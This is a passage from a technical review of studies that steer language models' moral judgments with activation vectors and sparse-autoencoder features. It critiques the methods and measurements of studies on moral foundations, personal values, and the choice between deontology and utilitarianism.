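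### Whether one foundation moved without the others

For each edit, Yu and colleagues report only the rating for the foundation they steered, not the ratings for the other four. A vector that made the model give higher numbers generally would therefore look like a success for every foundation.

Yu and colleagues' measurements give reason to expect spillover. On the Reddit posts, loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, at 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, which contradicts the theory's grouping. Geometrically, the foundations look more like three groups, with care and sanctity each on their own and fairness, loyalty and authority close together, although Yu and colleagues present the results as support for a morality with several separate dimensions.

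In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, a small Norwegian experiment, Andersen and Dichas (2026) steered Google's Gemma 4 E4B with a vector for loyalty as opposed to betrayal. They report scores for all five moral foundations, each on a scale from 6 to 36.

| Foundation | Unedited | Loyalty vector added | Loyalty vector subtracted | Norwegian respondents |
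|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 26.7 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 29.9 | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 30.4 | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 30.6 | 26.3 | 20.0 |

Adding the vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, which would have looked like a success if loyalty were the only score checked, but it also raised authority by more than eight points. Subtracting the vector should have lowered loyalty but instead raised it slightly. Both edits lowered the high scores and raised the low ones, so they mostly flattened the profile.

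Some joint movement is reasonable, since loyalty and authority scores also correlate at 0.67 among the 1,282 Norwegian respondents. The experiment was also much cruder than Yu and colleagues' work, because Andersen and Dichas built the vector from a single pair of sentences, applied it at one fixed layer, and chose its strength on a different model. This edit would have failed Yu and colleagues' requirement of a straight line through both positive and negative strengths, but a vector that raised all five ratings when added and lowered them all when subtracted would pass.

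### Transfer to personal values and politics

Two other measures provide better evidence against a general preference for high numbers. Yu and colleagues built a dense vector from the difference between care and authority scenes and chose the layer where it most separated the two ratings. Without refitting it, they measured its effect on the Schwartz Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers ten basic values such as benevolence and tradition, and on a single question about political ideology. The questionnaire's scoring subtracts each model's average rating, so a general shift towards higher numbers would cancel out.

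Steering towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, as well as self-transcendence, the broader group that contains them. It should also lower tradition and conformity, and the broader group they belong to, conservation. Across 14 models and these six outcomes, 64 of 84 slopes (76%) had the predicted sign. The prediction held less often for the political question, where steering towards care made only 4 of 14 models more liberal. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that chat training discourages models from taking political positions.

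The 84 results are not independent, because the score for self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence. A slope with the predicted sign also counts as correct even if it is only 0.001. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the predictions on all six values, but the strongest edit raised universalism by about 0.07 points. Still, the agreement in many models is hard to explain if the vector had nothing to do with care or authority. This transfer may not be desirable, since Anthropic counted a similar spread from abortion to immigration as a side effect. Yu and colleagues ran the transfer test only with dense vectors, so it doesn't show that SAE features transfer.

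### What a questionnaire rating can show

Yu and colleagues took all of these ratings from next-token probabilities, so the models never wrote an answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already shown that such probabilities can differ greatly from what chat models write, especially on sensitive subjects where they may refuse to answer.

Steering may change a model's preference for an answer's label instead of its content. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this by building a steering vector and keeping it fixed while they relabeled the answer options. They used NormBank, a dataset that classes behavior in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. With the original letters, the vector shifted answers towards the intended class by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. After one relabeling, it still shifted answers towards the old letters by 3.00,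 while its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33, slightly in the wrong direction. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday moral judgments, the effect followed the meaning rather than the letters.

Gao and colleagues took their activations after the model had read the answer options, so their vectors could encode the option letters directly. Yu and colleagues built their vectors from scenes without answer options, which makes this failure less likely. But they chose layers by the change in ratings, so they could still have selected a layer where the vector happened to raise the probability of the token "5". Reversing the scale, so that 5 means strong disagreement, would be a simple check.

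Models often fail that check even without steering. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations and analyzed their written answers. Most models were about as consistent as people when the questions were reworded, but much less consistent when the answer options were reversed. The chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the four models that Yu and colleagues steered with SAE features, were among the least consistent. With the options reversed, Llama kept only 28% of its answers and Qwen only 19%, on one questionnaire each.

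Andersen and Dichas saw something similar. Three of their six models failed an attention check, which asks questions with an obvious answer. Those models' scores still looked close to the human average because they tended to give middling ratings to everything. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99% chance of passing with the normal scale but only about 30% with the scale reversed. Telling it to answer as a typical Norwegian adult raised its chance on the reversed scale to 98%, so the prompt can affect even whether a model engages with a questionnaire.

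Jung and colleagues tested whether such ratings predict what a model does by comparing models' moral foundations scores with their advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance. If they do, a model with a high authority score should advise against defying authority more often than other models. The correlations were weakly positive or negative for all five foundations. But the questionnaires correlated with each other in the ways that psychologists find in humans. The transfer from moral foundations to Schwartz values is likewise evidence of a relationship between questionnaires, and Jung and colleagues' results suggest that such a relationship can exist without a link to behavior.

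Later studies also found a gap between models' self-reports and their behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted the behavior of 25 models poorly, even when the statements closely matched the scenarios. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested a questionnaire designed for language models, which did no better. On one trait related to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so replacing the questionnaire with an AI judge may not solve the problem. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that declared values only weakly matched choices in scenarios, in humans as well as models.

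All of these comparisons are between different models, so they don't rule out that steering a single model changes its ratings and its advice together. Testing this would require steering a model and reading the advice it writes, which Yu and colleagues did not do. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure effects on refusals, bias or toxicity.

### Steering values with single features

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Should I always be nice to others?". The models wrote a short thought before answering yes or no. The questions covered 17 traits and values, including achievement, empathy and social cynicism, and the models answered in the roles of 125 invented people with different jobs and personalities.

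Kang and colleagues chose the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt, rather than features with moral labels. They multiplied each feature's activation on those words by 100, one feature at a time. Amplifying feature 1312 in Gemma changed the answers to two questions about achievement. In one condition, the model answered that it would continue until everything was perfect and would not hang around doing nothing. In the other, it gave the opposite answer to both questions.

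A single feature usually affected several values, about four on average. To predict which ones, Kang and colleagues built a causal graph for each model, with arrows from values to the values they seemed to influence. They used a standard algorithm that starts by linking every pair of values, removes a link when the two values are statistically independent once others are held fixed, and then gives directions to the remaining links where it can. The data came from 2,525 combinations of roles and features. For comparison, they used GPT-4o to draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory of human values.

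The table shows how often values changed in new roles and on new questions, according to whether each graph had predicted a change.

| Edit | Model's own graph: predicted | Model's own graph: not predicted | GPT-4o's graph: predicted | GPT-4o's graph: not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, Gemma | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| SAE feature, Llama | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |
| Role prompt, Gemma | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
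| Role prompt, Llama | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |

The graph helped predict the effects of SAE edits in Llama but barely did so in Gemma, where values it predicted would stay the same changed almost as often as those it predicted would change. GPT-4o's graph was worse than no graph, because the values it predicted would stay the same changed more than those it predicted would change. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from human values, though a single graph drawn by GPT-4o is a weak proxy for human values.

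The word "causal" also needs care because the algorithm assumes that no hidden factor influences two values at once, and a role or a feature can do that. If playing an energy manager makes a model more ambitious and less religious, the two values will change together even if neither affects the other. Kang and colleagues accept that an edit can act on several values directly, and they attribute the unpredicted changes to this.

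The paper presents SAE steering as more precise than role prompts, which directly changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. But a role changes the model's whole personality, so it would be expected to have wider effects. The comparison doesn't show that steering a feature changes fewer values than a prompt with an equally strong effect on the target value.

The same feature could also raise a value in one role and lower it in another. For each feature and value, Kang and colleagues recorded the share of roles in which the value rose, fell or stayed the same, and compared the shares in the training and test roles using cosine similarity. The average similarity was above 0.75 for nearly every feature. But similarity can be high even when the effect reverses, if the value stays the same in most roles. If a feature raised a value in 10% of training roles and lowered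 it in 10% of test roles, with no change in the rest, the similarity would still be 0.99. Some pairs still scored low, such as feature 1312 and social cynicism in Gemma, at 0.10.

Two further checks tested whether the edits changed values or just disrupted the answers. The written thought contradicted the final answer in 18% of Gemma's responses before steering and 20% after, and in 15% of Llama's both times, so steering left the two about as consistent as before. Of the changed answers to questions about the same value, about one in five moved against the majority. That is better than chance, but perhaps not by much, since if five answers moved in random directions, an average of about 1.6 would go against the majority.

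Kang and colleagues compared the best feature for each value with an instruction that defined the value and told the model to favor or reject it. In Gemma, the features were better at raising values and the instructions were better at lowering them. In Llama, the reverse was true. The comparison somewhat favored the features, because each was the best of 25 candidates, while the instruction had a single fixed wording. Kang and colleagues report no test of general ability after the hundredfold increase.

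## Steering between duty and consequence

Deontology judges an act by whether it respects duties and rules, such as the duty not to lie. Utilitarianism judges it by its effects on everyone's welfare, so it can recommend a lie that saves a life. Three studies from 2026 report successfully steering models from one towards the other, or making them more or less willing to break a rule when circumstances favor doing so. None uses SAE features. One blocks signals inside a layer, and the other two mainly add vectors computed directly from activations.

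*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) tests steering in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on one dilemma, whether to report a parent who has committed a crime. Tlaie wrote two short texts, one stating that only duties matter and the other that only consequences do. The steering method, SARA, measures how similar the prompt's activations are to those of the text to imitate (s₁) and the text to avoid (s₂), then multiplies the prompt's activations by 1 + s₁ − s₂. This strengthens patterns that already resemble the target and weakens the others.

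Two larger language models classified the answers by ethical school. Steering towards duty produced more duty-based answers and steering towards consequences produced more utilitarian ones, although the results were mixed in the middle layers. In Tlaie's examples, the model always advised reporting the parent and only its reasons changed. Those reasons may not fit the intended school. In the post *Introducing SARA*, the answer steered towards utilitarianism appeals to human rights and accountability, which few utilitarians would put first.

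One reader of the post also questioned how SARA compares texts of different lengths. SARA first uses singular value decomposition to reduce each set of activations to its main patterns. The sign of each pattern is arbitrary, so whether two texts count as similar can depend on the software's sign convention.

### Finding and gating branch points

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, looked for the layers where a model's processing of the two theories diverges. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, followed by the feed-forward (MLP) block described earlier. A layer is a "branch point" if some of its attention heads are used for both theories but the feed-forward units for each theory differ.

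To find the heads, Yuan and colleagues used ETHICS, a benchmark with separate question sets for several moral theories. They trained a linear predictor on each head's output and kept the heads whose predictions correlated well enough with the correct labels (at least 0.40 in Llama 2). They counted heads that passed for both theories as shared.

They found the feed-forward units without any moral data. The model's output layer has a direction for every token, and they used the one for the first token of "utilitarianism" or "deontology". They assigned a unit to a theory if its input weights aligned with that direction more than the layer's average, by at least half a standard deviation in Llama 2.

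The method for steering towards utilitarianism computes the feed-forward units twice, once normally and once with the shared heads' contribution removed from the input. Units that belong only to deontology use the values from the second computation, and all other units use those from the first. The deontology-only units can still receive signals from other heads and from earlier layers.

The method is less localized than the term "branch point" suggests. The overlap between the two theories' units only has to be below a threshold, which Yuan and colleagues set at 100%, so any difference between the two sets meets it. In Llama 2, every layer from 7 to 31 has shared heads and can therefore be edited.

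The choice of units is also loose. The procedure selected 30.6% of units for utilitarianism and 30.3% for deontology, close to the 31% of values in a bell curve that lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean. The two sets have about 9.9% of all units in common, and two unrelated sets of that size would have about 9.3%. Almost any two words would probably give similar numbers, so they are no evidence that the units are related to ethics.

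The gate still had large effects. The table gives the utilitarian score, which runs from 0% (always deontological) to 100%.

| Model | Unedited | Steered towards utilitarianism | Steered towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

When Yuan and colleagues steered Vicuna towards utilitarianism, its utilitarian score fell from 81% to 61%. This is the wrong direction, though they describe it only as a milder response. Steering towards deontology also made Vicuna more deontological, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the feed-forward block in general. Gating an equal number of randomly chosen units would test this, but they did not include that comparison.

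An ordinary prompt was also better at making a model follow one theory entirely. When told to give either theory a weight of 100%, Llama 2 and Vicuna scored within 0.1 points of the target. But prompts failed at mixtures. When told to give utilitarianism a weight of 40%, Llama 2 scored about 10%.

### Calibrating the mixture

To produce mixtures, Yuan and colleagues added a second method. They ran the gated models on about 14,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and recorded the residual stream under each gate. At each branch point, they used a technique from brain-wave analysis to extract a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d. The direction u is the one along which the recorded vectors vary most under the utilitarian gate relative to the deontological gate, and d is the reverse. Unlike a dense vector, which is computed only from the averages, these directions are computed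 only from the variation around them. Flipping the sign of u or d changes the edit but not the variation, so the method also needs a rule for choosing signs.

The user chooses two weights that add up to 1, w_U for utilitarianism and w_D for deontology. The method treats the residual vector's projections on u and d as scores and converts them into shares:

utilitarian share = exp(u·h) / (exp(u·h) + exp(d·h))

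(The full formula multiplies both projections by a constant, which is 1 in all three models.) The edit Δ should make this share equal w_U. Dividing the deontological share by the utilitarian one and taking logarithms gives

(d − u)·(h + Δ) = ln(w_D / w_U)

Many edits satisfy this equation, and the method uses the shortest. Let a = d − u. Any part of Δ at right angles to a makes the edit longer without changing the left side, so the shortest edit is a multiple of a:

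Δ = a · [ln(w_D / w_U) − a·h] / ‖a‖²

Suppose the target utilitarian share is 80%, so the target value of a·h is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. Suppose also that u and d are perpendicular and have length 1, so ‖a‖² = 2, and that the current projections are u·h = 0.5 and d·h = 0.9. The current utilitarian share is then about 40%, and a·h = 0.4. The multiplier is (−1.386 − 0.4)/2 = −0.893, so the edit adds 0.893 along u and subtracts 0.893 along d. The new projections are 1.393 and 0.007, which give a utilitarian share of exp(1.393) / (exp(1.393) + exp(0.007)) = 80%.

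This is a form of clamping, because it gives the projection on *a* the same value for every text. The algebra guarantees the share inside the layer, but how often the model writes "utilitarian" has to be measured. With a target of 80%, the measured scores were 82.7% for Llama 2, 93.7% for Vicuna and 78.0% for Yi. Over all eleven targets from 0% to 100%, the average miss was 2.2, 4.7 and 8.6 points respectively. For Vicuna, calibration alone could not separate targets above 50% from those below it, so the experimenters first applied the gate for the favored theory.

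With targets of 20% or less, the median score was close to zero, so a typical answer was almost purely deontological, and a minority of more utilitarian answers raised the average. A user who wants every answer to give some weight to welfare would not get that with these targets.

The calibrated models mostly kept their performance on arithmetic, trivia and translation, but Vicuna and Yi did noticeably worse when the target was close to fully deontological. The time per token also rose by 15% in Vicuna, 39% in Yi and 52% in Llama 2.

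### Naming a theory

The utilitarian score depends on a fixed answer format. The prompt asks for a verdict on someone's behavior and a one-sentence reason, which must begin with "From a" and the name of one of the two theories. Yuan and colleagues read the probabilities of the next token at that point:

utilitarian score = p(utilitarianism) / (p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology))

Each p is the probability of the first token of the theory's name, so the score measures which theory the model names. The feed-forward units to gate were also chosen using the output directions of those same tokens, so the gate might work partly by making one word less likely.

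Two checks suggest that steering changes more than the name of the theory in the answer. In the first, human readers reviewed 100 answers from each model and judged that the reason matched the named theory in 81% of Llama 2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. In the second, Llama 2 had to choose whether rights or overall welfare should take priority in general, with no theory named. It chose welfare 88% of the time when the target was 80%, and 35% of the time when the target was 40%. However, a model could endorse an abstract principle without applying it to a case. Every answer in the main experiment included a verdict on a case, but Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the verdicts changed.

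In a repeat of the experiment on another collection of everyday dilemmas, the gates moved Llama 2's score from 42.7% to either 67.9% or 5.8%, depending on which was used. When justice replaced deontology, the gate against utilitarianism lowered the score only from 62.1% to 37.6%.

### Separating the framing from the verdict

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) measured the verdict instead. A model might answer questions about rules differently from questions about outcomes, but comparing the two directly could mislead. If most rule-based questions in a dataset described forbidden acts, a direction that seemed to represent "rules" might actually represent "unacceptable".

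Shi therefore varied the framing and the correct verdict independently. Half of the questions cite a rule ("Given the social rule that …, is this action acceptable?") and half ask the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. In each half, the correct answer is "acceptable" for half the questions and "unacceptable" for the rest. The training set has 180 questions of each of the four kinds. Shi then trained one linear classifier to recognize the framing and another to recognize the correct verdict, and used each classifier's weights as a direction.

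| Model | Framing direction and framing | Framing direction and verdict | Verdict direction and verdict | Between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

The figures are correlations across the training questions. The balanced design makes framing and verdict uncorrelated, so the last column is less surprising than it looks. Two directions that track them as closely as Qwen's do could not have a correlation much above 0.27. The table still shows that a linear classifier can decode framing and verdict separately from the same activations.

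The activation classifier may identify a question's moral framing by doing little more than recognizing stock phrases. It was right every time on test questions that used the same templates as the training questions, but so was a classifier that only counted words. Shi then wrote 32 questions with new phrasings. The activation classifier scored 0.594 (19 out of 32), which random guessing would match or beat almost one time in five. The word counter fell to 0.500, while a detector with a hand-written list of keywords scored 0.750. Shi acknowledges this limitation and claims only that models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, not that they have adopted a moral theory.

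### How framing vectors changed verdicts

Shi added the framing direction to Qwen's residual stream at about 14% of the stream's usual length and measured the change in the log odds of "acceptable" versus "unacceptable" (counting "yes" as "acceptable" and "no" as "unacceptable"). On rule-framed questions, this raised the log odds by 2.03 where the correct answer was "acceptable", multiplying the odds by about 7.6, and by 2.88 where it was "unacceptable". Divided by their standard deviations, these shifts give effect sizes of 1.03 and 1.66, which are large by the usual conventions. Subtracting the direction on outcome-framed questions lowered the log odds by 0.64 and 1.38 for the same two groups, with effect sizes of 0.40 and 1.14.

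However, another table in the paper, which compares layers, gives a shift of −1.08 instead of +2.03 for what appears to be the same model, layer, strength and kind of question. Shi doesn't explain the difference, so even the sign of that effect is uncertain. The comparison with random directions is more encouraging, though it used only two. At a lower strength, the framing direction produced an average absolute shift of 1.72, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for the random directions.

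Steering raised accuracy from 0.613 to 0.650, a net gain of nine correct answers out of 240. Eight of the nine came from the 60 outcome-framed questions where the correct answer was "acceptable". The unedited model got only 11 of these right, so any edit that made it output "acceptable" more often could have helped.

Shi argues against that explanation with ten pairs of questions in which the same scenario has opposite correct answers under the two framings. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and two patients. Giving it to the 70-year-old who was first in line is acceptable under a first-come rule but not if the aim is to save the most years of life. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule-framed questions from four to seven out of ten and changed none of the outcome-framed answers. But a general push towards "acceptable" would also help with the rule-framed doctor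 question, since "acceptable" is the correct answer there. Shi also suggests that the model was too confident in its outcome-framed answers for the edit to flip them. Only three answers changed, which is too few to settle the matter.

Removing the framing direction had almost no selective effect, so the model doesn't depend on it. On neutral prompts, the direction's activity was also unrelated to whether the model reasoned from rules or from outcomes (a correlation of −0.06).

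### Circumstances that favor breaking a rule

People's moral judgments depend on circumstances as well as principles. Someone who would not smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) wrote up to three variations of each dilemma in a set where one option breaks a moral rule. The consequentialist variation spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, the emotional one describes the suffering vividly, and the relational one replaces a stranger with someone close. The variations made nearly all of the 22 models tested more likely to choose the rule-breaking option, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

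They then tried to control this effect in Llama-3.1-8B's chat version. For each type of variation, they subtracted the activations on the original dilemma from those on the varied one and took a weighted average:

s = Σ wᵢ (hᵢ,varied − hᵢ,original) / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the increase in the probability of breaking the rule in dilemma i, or zero if the probability fell. They added α times s at every token and rescaled the result to its original length. The tests used 32 new dilemmas, with α from −5 to 5 and three question formats. They also presented the options in both orders, so a preference for the letter A should cancel out.

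| Vector | Change in rule-breaking per unit of α | MMLU at α = −5 / 0 / 5 | ETHICS at α = −5 / 0 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 2.2 points | 67.7 / 68.8 / 67.8 | 61.5 / 65.5 / 64.2 |
| Emotional | 2.6 points | 65.8 / 68.8 / 66.9 | 62.8 / 65.5 / 62.2 |
| Relational | 1.7 points | 65.7 / 68.8 / 67.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 / 65.3 |

All three effects were statistically reliable. On these dilemmas, the consequentialist details made the unsteered model about 9 points more likely to break the rule. According to the fitted line, an α of about −4 cancels this increase, and an α of about −1 cancels the effect of the emotional details. Stronger edits overcorrect.

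It is less clear that the vectors change how sensitive the model is to context. Sauter and Schirmer compare steered answers to the varied dilemmas with unsteered answers to the originals. When they steered the originals, rule-breaking changed by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit, slightly more than on the varied versions. If the same vector were applied to both sets of dilemmas, as it would be in a deployed model, the gap in rule-breaking between them would hardly change. Combining the two fitted lines for the consequentialist vector gives a gap of about 9.5 points without steering and 11 points at α = −5. The edit therefore seems to make the model more or less likely to break rules in general. A legal assistant steered to ignore sympathetic details would break fewer rules overall but might still treat sympathetic cases differently.

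Capability losses grew with steering strength but were moderate. Accuracy on MMLU fell by up to 3.1 points. Performance on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible continuations of a text, also fell at extreme strengths, though light steering with the consequentialist or emotional vector raised it by up to a point. Sauter and Schirmer summarize the losses on all three benchmarks as 1 to 3 points, but the consequentialist vector at strength −5 lowered the ETHICS average by 4 points.

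Even that average understates the loss, because two of the five ETHICS tests, deontology and justice, stayed at about 50% at every strength. That is the level of guessing, so they couldn't show any damage. The average loss on the other three was 6.6 points, and the largest was on the utilitarianism test, where accuracy fell from 70.1% to 61.5%.

### Scores that allow only two answers

All three 2026 studies score moral judgments by comparing two options, whether these are the names of theories, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", or keeping and breaking a rule. Such scores are easy to compute and don't require a judge to interpret free text, but the score for an option can rise even when the model becomes less likely to choose it. Suppose an edit cuts the probability that a model names utilitarianism from 30% to 3%, and the probability that it names deontology from 20% to 0.5%. The utilitarian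 score used by Yuan and colleagues would rise from 60% to 86%.

A two-way score also cannot represent answers that combine both kinds of reason. Yuan and colleagues discard answers that discuss both theories, along with others that break the format. Under the gates, they discarded from 1% of Llama 2's answers to 15% of Yi's. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) instead represents each step of a model's reasoning as a mixture of five ethical frameworks.

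The studies also measure different parts of a moral judgment. Tlaie's edits changed the model's reasons but not its decision. The edits by Shi and by Sauter and Schirmer changed decisions, but these studies did not check whether the reasons changed too. To find out whether a model has moved from one theory to the other, an experimenter has to score its reasons for each theory separately and compare the vectors for the two theories. Xu and Sun did both and found the vectors largely interchangeable.

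## Do vectors for rival ethical theories do different things?

A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce overall welfare. Xu and Sun therefore judge a steering vector for either theory by the reasons it makes a model give.

The usual controls, no steering and a random vector of the same length, can't show whether a vector is specific to one ethical theory. Suppose a "Kantian" vector makes a model's answers more Kantian than they are under either control. It might only make the model reason more about ethics in general, in which case it would probably raise the utilitarian score too. An experimenter who measures only the Kantian score would miss this.

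### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun add a comparison with a vector built in the same way for the rival theory. They call this the competing-target test.

To build the vectors, the experimenters gave a model 64 situations from two published collections of moral dilemmas, each under two instructions. The neutral instruction asks for a decision and a short explanation. The other asks for the same under Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, and defines the theory. The vector for each theory is the average difference in activations between the two instructions, measured at the last prompt token. Two other ways of turning the differences into a vector gave almost the same direction. The experimenters added each vector at layer 20 of 32, at the last prompt token and at every token the model wrote.

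A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, then graded every free-text answer for both theories. For each theory, an answer could earn up to two points for using the theory's standard, two for applying it to the situation and two for supporting the conclusion with it. The total was divided by six to give a score Y between 0 and 1. Naming a theory or reaching its verdict earned no points by itself.

Let t be the target theory, r its rival and q any prompt or edit, with q = 0 for the unsteered model. The selectivity of q is how much further it moves the target's score than the rival's:

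selectivity(q) = [Yₜ(q) − Yₜ(0)] − [Yᵣ(q) − Yᵣ(0)]

The specificity for t compares the two vectors on the same score:

specificity(t) = Yₜ(vₜ) − Yₜ(vᵣ)

The test uses the mean of the specificities for the two theories. That mean equals the mean of the two vectors' selectivities, because the unsteered scores cancel. The invented scores below show the arithmetic.

| Control | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
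|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Random vector | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Kantian vector | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Kantian prompt | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Utilitarian prompt | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, compared with 0.01 for the random vector, so it would pass the usual controls. But it also raises the utilitarian score by 0.16, so its selectivity is only 0.04. The utilitarian vector raises the utilitarian score by 0.18 and the Kantian score by 0.16, so its selectivity is 0.02, and the mean for the two vectors is 0.03. Comparing the vectors on each score gives the same result, with differences of 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 on the Kantian score and 0.68 − 0.66 = 0.02 on the utilitarian score. For the prompts, the two specificities are 0.90 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.85.

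Averaging over the two theories guards against mistaking one vector's greater overall strength for specificity. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by an extra 0.10, the specificity for Kant would rise by 0.10, the specificity for utilitarianism would fall by 0.10, and the mean would stay the same. The changes cancel exactly only when the general effect is equally large on both scores.

A small experiment can miss a real difference, so failing to find one is poor evidence that two vectors are interchangeable. Xu and Sun instead set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), or half of one grading point, as the smallest useful difference. They count a pair of vectors as below the margin only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the mean specificity is lower than 1/12 and a second statistical test gives the same result. Prompts are the positive control. If the grader couldn't distinguish a Kantian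 prompt's answers from a utilitarian prompt's, its failure to separate the vectors would not be evidence that they have similar effects.

### Prompts separated the theories far better than vectors did

The experimenters ran the test on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They fixed the vectors, the steering strengths and the analysis before scoring eight held-out situations. The table gives the mean specificity on those eight situations. "Natural length" is the length of the average activation difference between the two instructions, before rescaling. The last three rows show results from the same experiment with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in place of the two theories.

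| Control | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory prompts, with definitions | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Theory vectors, main experiment's highest strength | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Theory vectors, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theory vectors, twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone prompts | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

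Prompts that only named a theory worked about as well as prompts that defined it, with scores from 0.74 to 0.98. In the main experiment, every combination of recipe and positive strength fell below the margin in all three models, and the highest upper bound was about 0.05. Xu and Sun repeated the test at the highest strength on 24 new situations. Across all 32 situations, the mean specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

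But the edits in the main experiment were small. The largest was between a sixth and a half of the natural length, and between 5% and 20% of the residual stream's length. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the total change in the two scores was less than 1/12. Two vectors that have almost no effect will pass any test of equivalence, so the rows at natural length and above are better evidence of whether the vectors are interchangeable.

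At those strengths, the evidence that the vectors are equivalent is weaker. At twice the natural length, the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.14 in Llama and from 0.00 to 0.11 in Qwen, so a useful difference remains possible in both models. OLMo's difference of 0.14 is above the margin, but even the utilitarian vector made its answers less utilitarian, and the Kantian vector did so more strongly. The quality of OLMo's text also fell by more than the experimenters' limits allowed. "Interchangeable" is therefore a little too strong for the larger edits. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the vectors separate the theories at most about a sixth as well as a prompt does.

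A few other edits also reached the margin. In OLMo, a pair of vectors built from instructions that only named the theories scored 0.12 at its natural length, and a pair applied at three layers at once scored 0.16. In Llama, moving the edit to layer 26 gave 0.09, all of it from the Kantian vector. The layers on either side gave no such result, which suggests that the layer 26 score was a chance finding among the 24 combinations tested.

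### Identical answers and the grader

The answers can also be compared word for word, without a grader. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a given prompt and edit produced exactly one answer. At the lower of the main experiment's two strengths, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical answers in about 20% of matched pairs in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. At the higher strength, the figures were 5%, 8% and 31%. The two prompts never produced identical answers.

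In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of the answers that were identical under both vectors differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of the identical answers matched the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed them.

In one example from OLMo, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either talk to the student and follow school policy or falsify evidence. The unsteered model chose to talk to the student, citing fairness, due process and the risk of harming an innocent person. The grader gave this answer 0.83 for both theories. When prompted for Kantian reasons, the model wrote about universal laws and treating the student as a means, and scored 1.00 for Kant and 0.00 for utilitarianism. Steering with either vector left the answer almost unchanged. The Kantian vector changed "procedures" to "policies" and reworded the ending.

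This example also shows that the grader was generous. It gave five of the six points for Kantian reasoning to an ordinary answer with no distinctively Kantian argument, so even an excellent Kantian vector could have raised that score by at most one point. The vector could still have lowered the utilitarian score, as the prompt did.

A second grader, Claude Opus 4.6, scored Kantian reasoning between 0.26 and 0.39 lower on average than the first. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.68 for utilitarian reasoning but only 0.22 to 0.34 for Kantian reasoning. Their scores still led to the same decision about every prompt and every pair of vectors that both graded in the main experiment. No person graded the answers. These limitations matter little for effects as large as those of the prompts, but they make differences of a few hundredths hard to interpret.

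The experiment also shows that small tests can be misleading. On four situations used to develop the method, three edits raised their own theories' scores by about 0.09 or 0.10 and passed a separate check for useful gains. On the held-out situations, the same edits lowered those scores by 0.02 to 0.07.

### What the two vectors share

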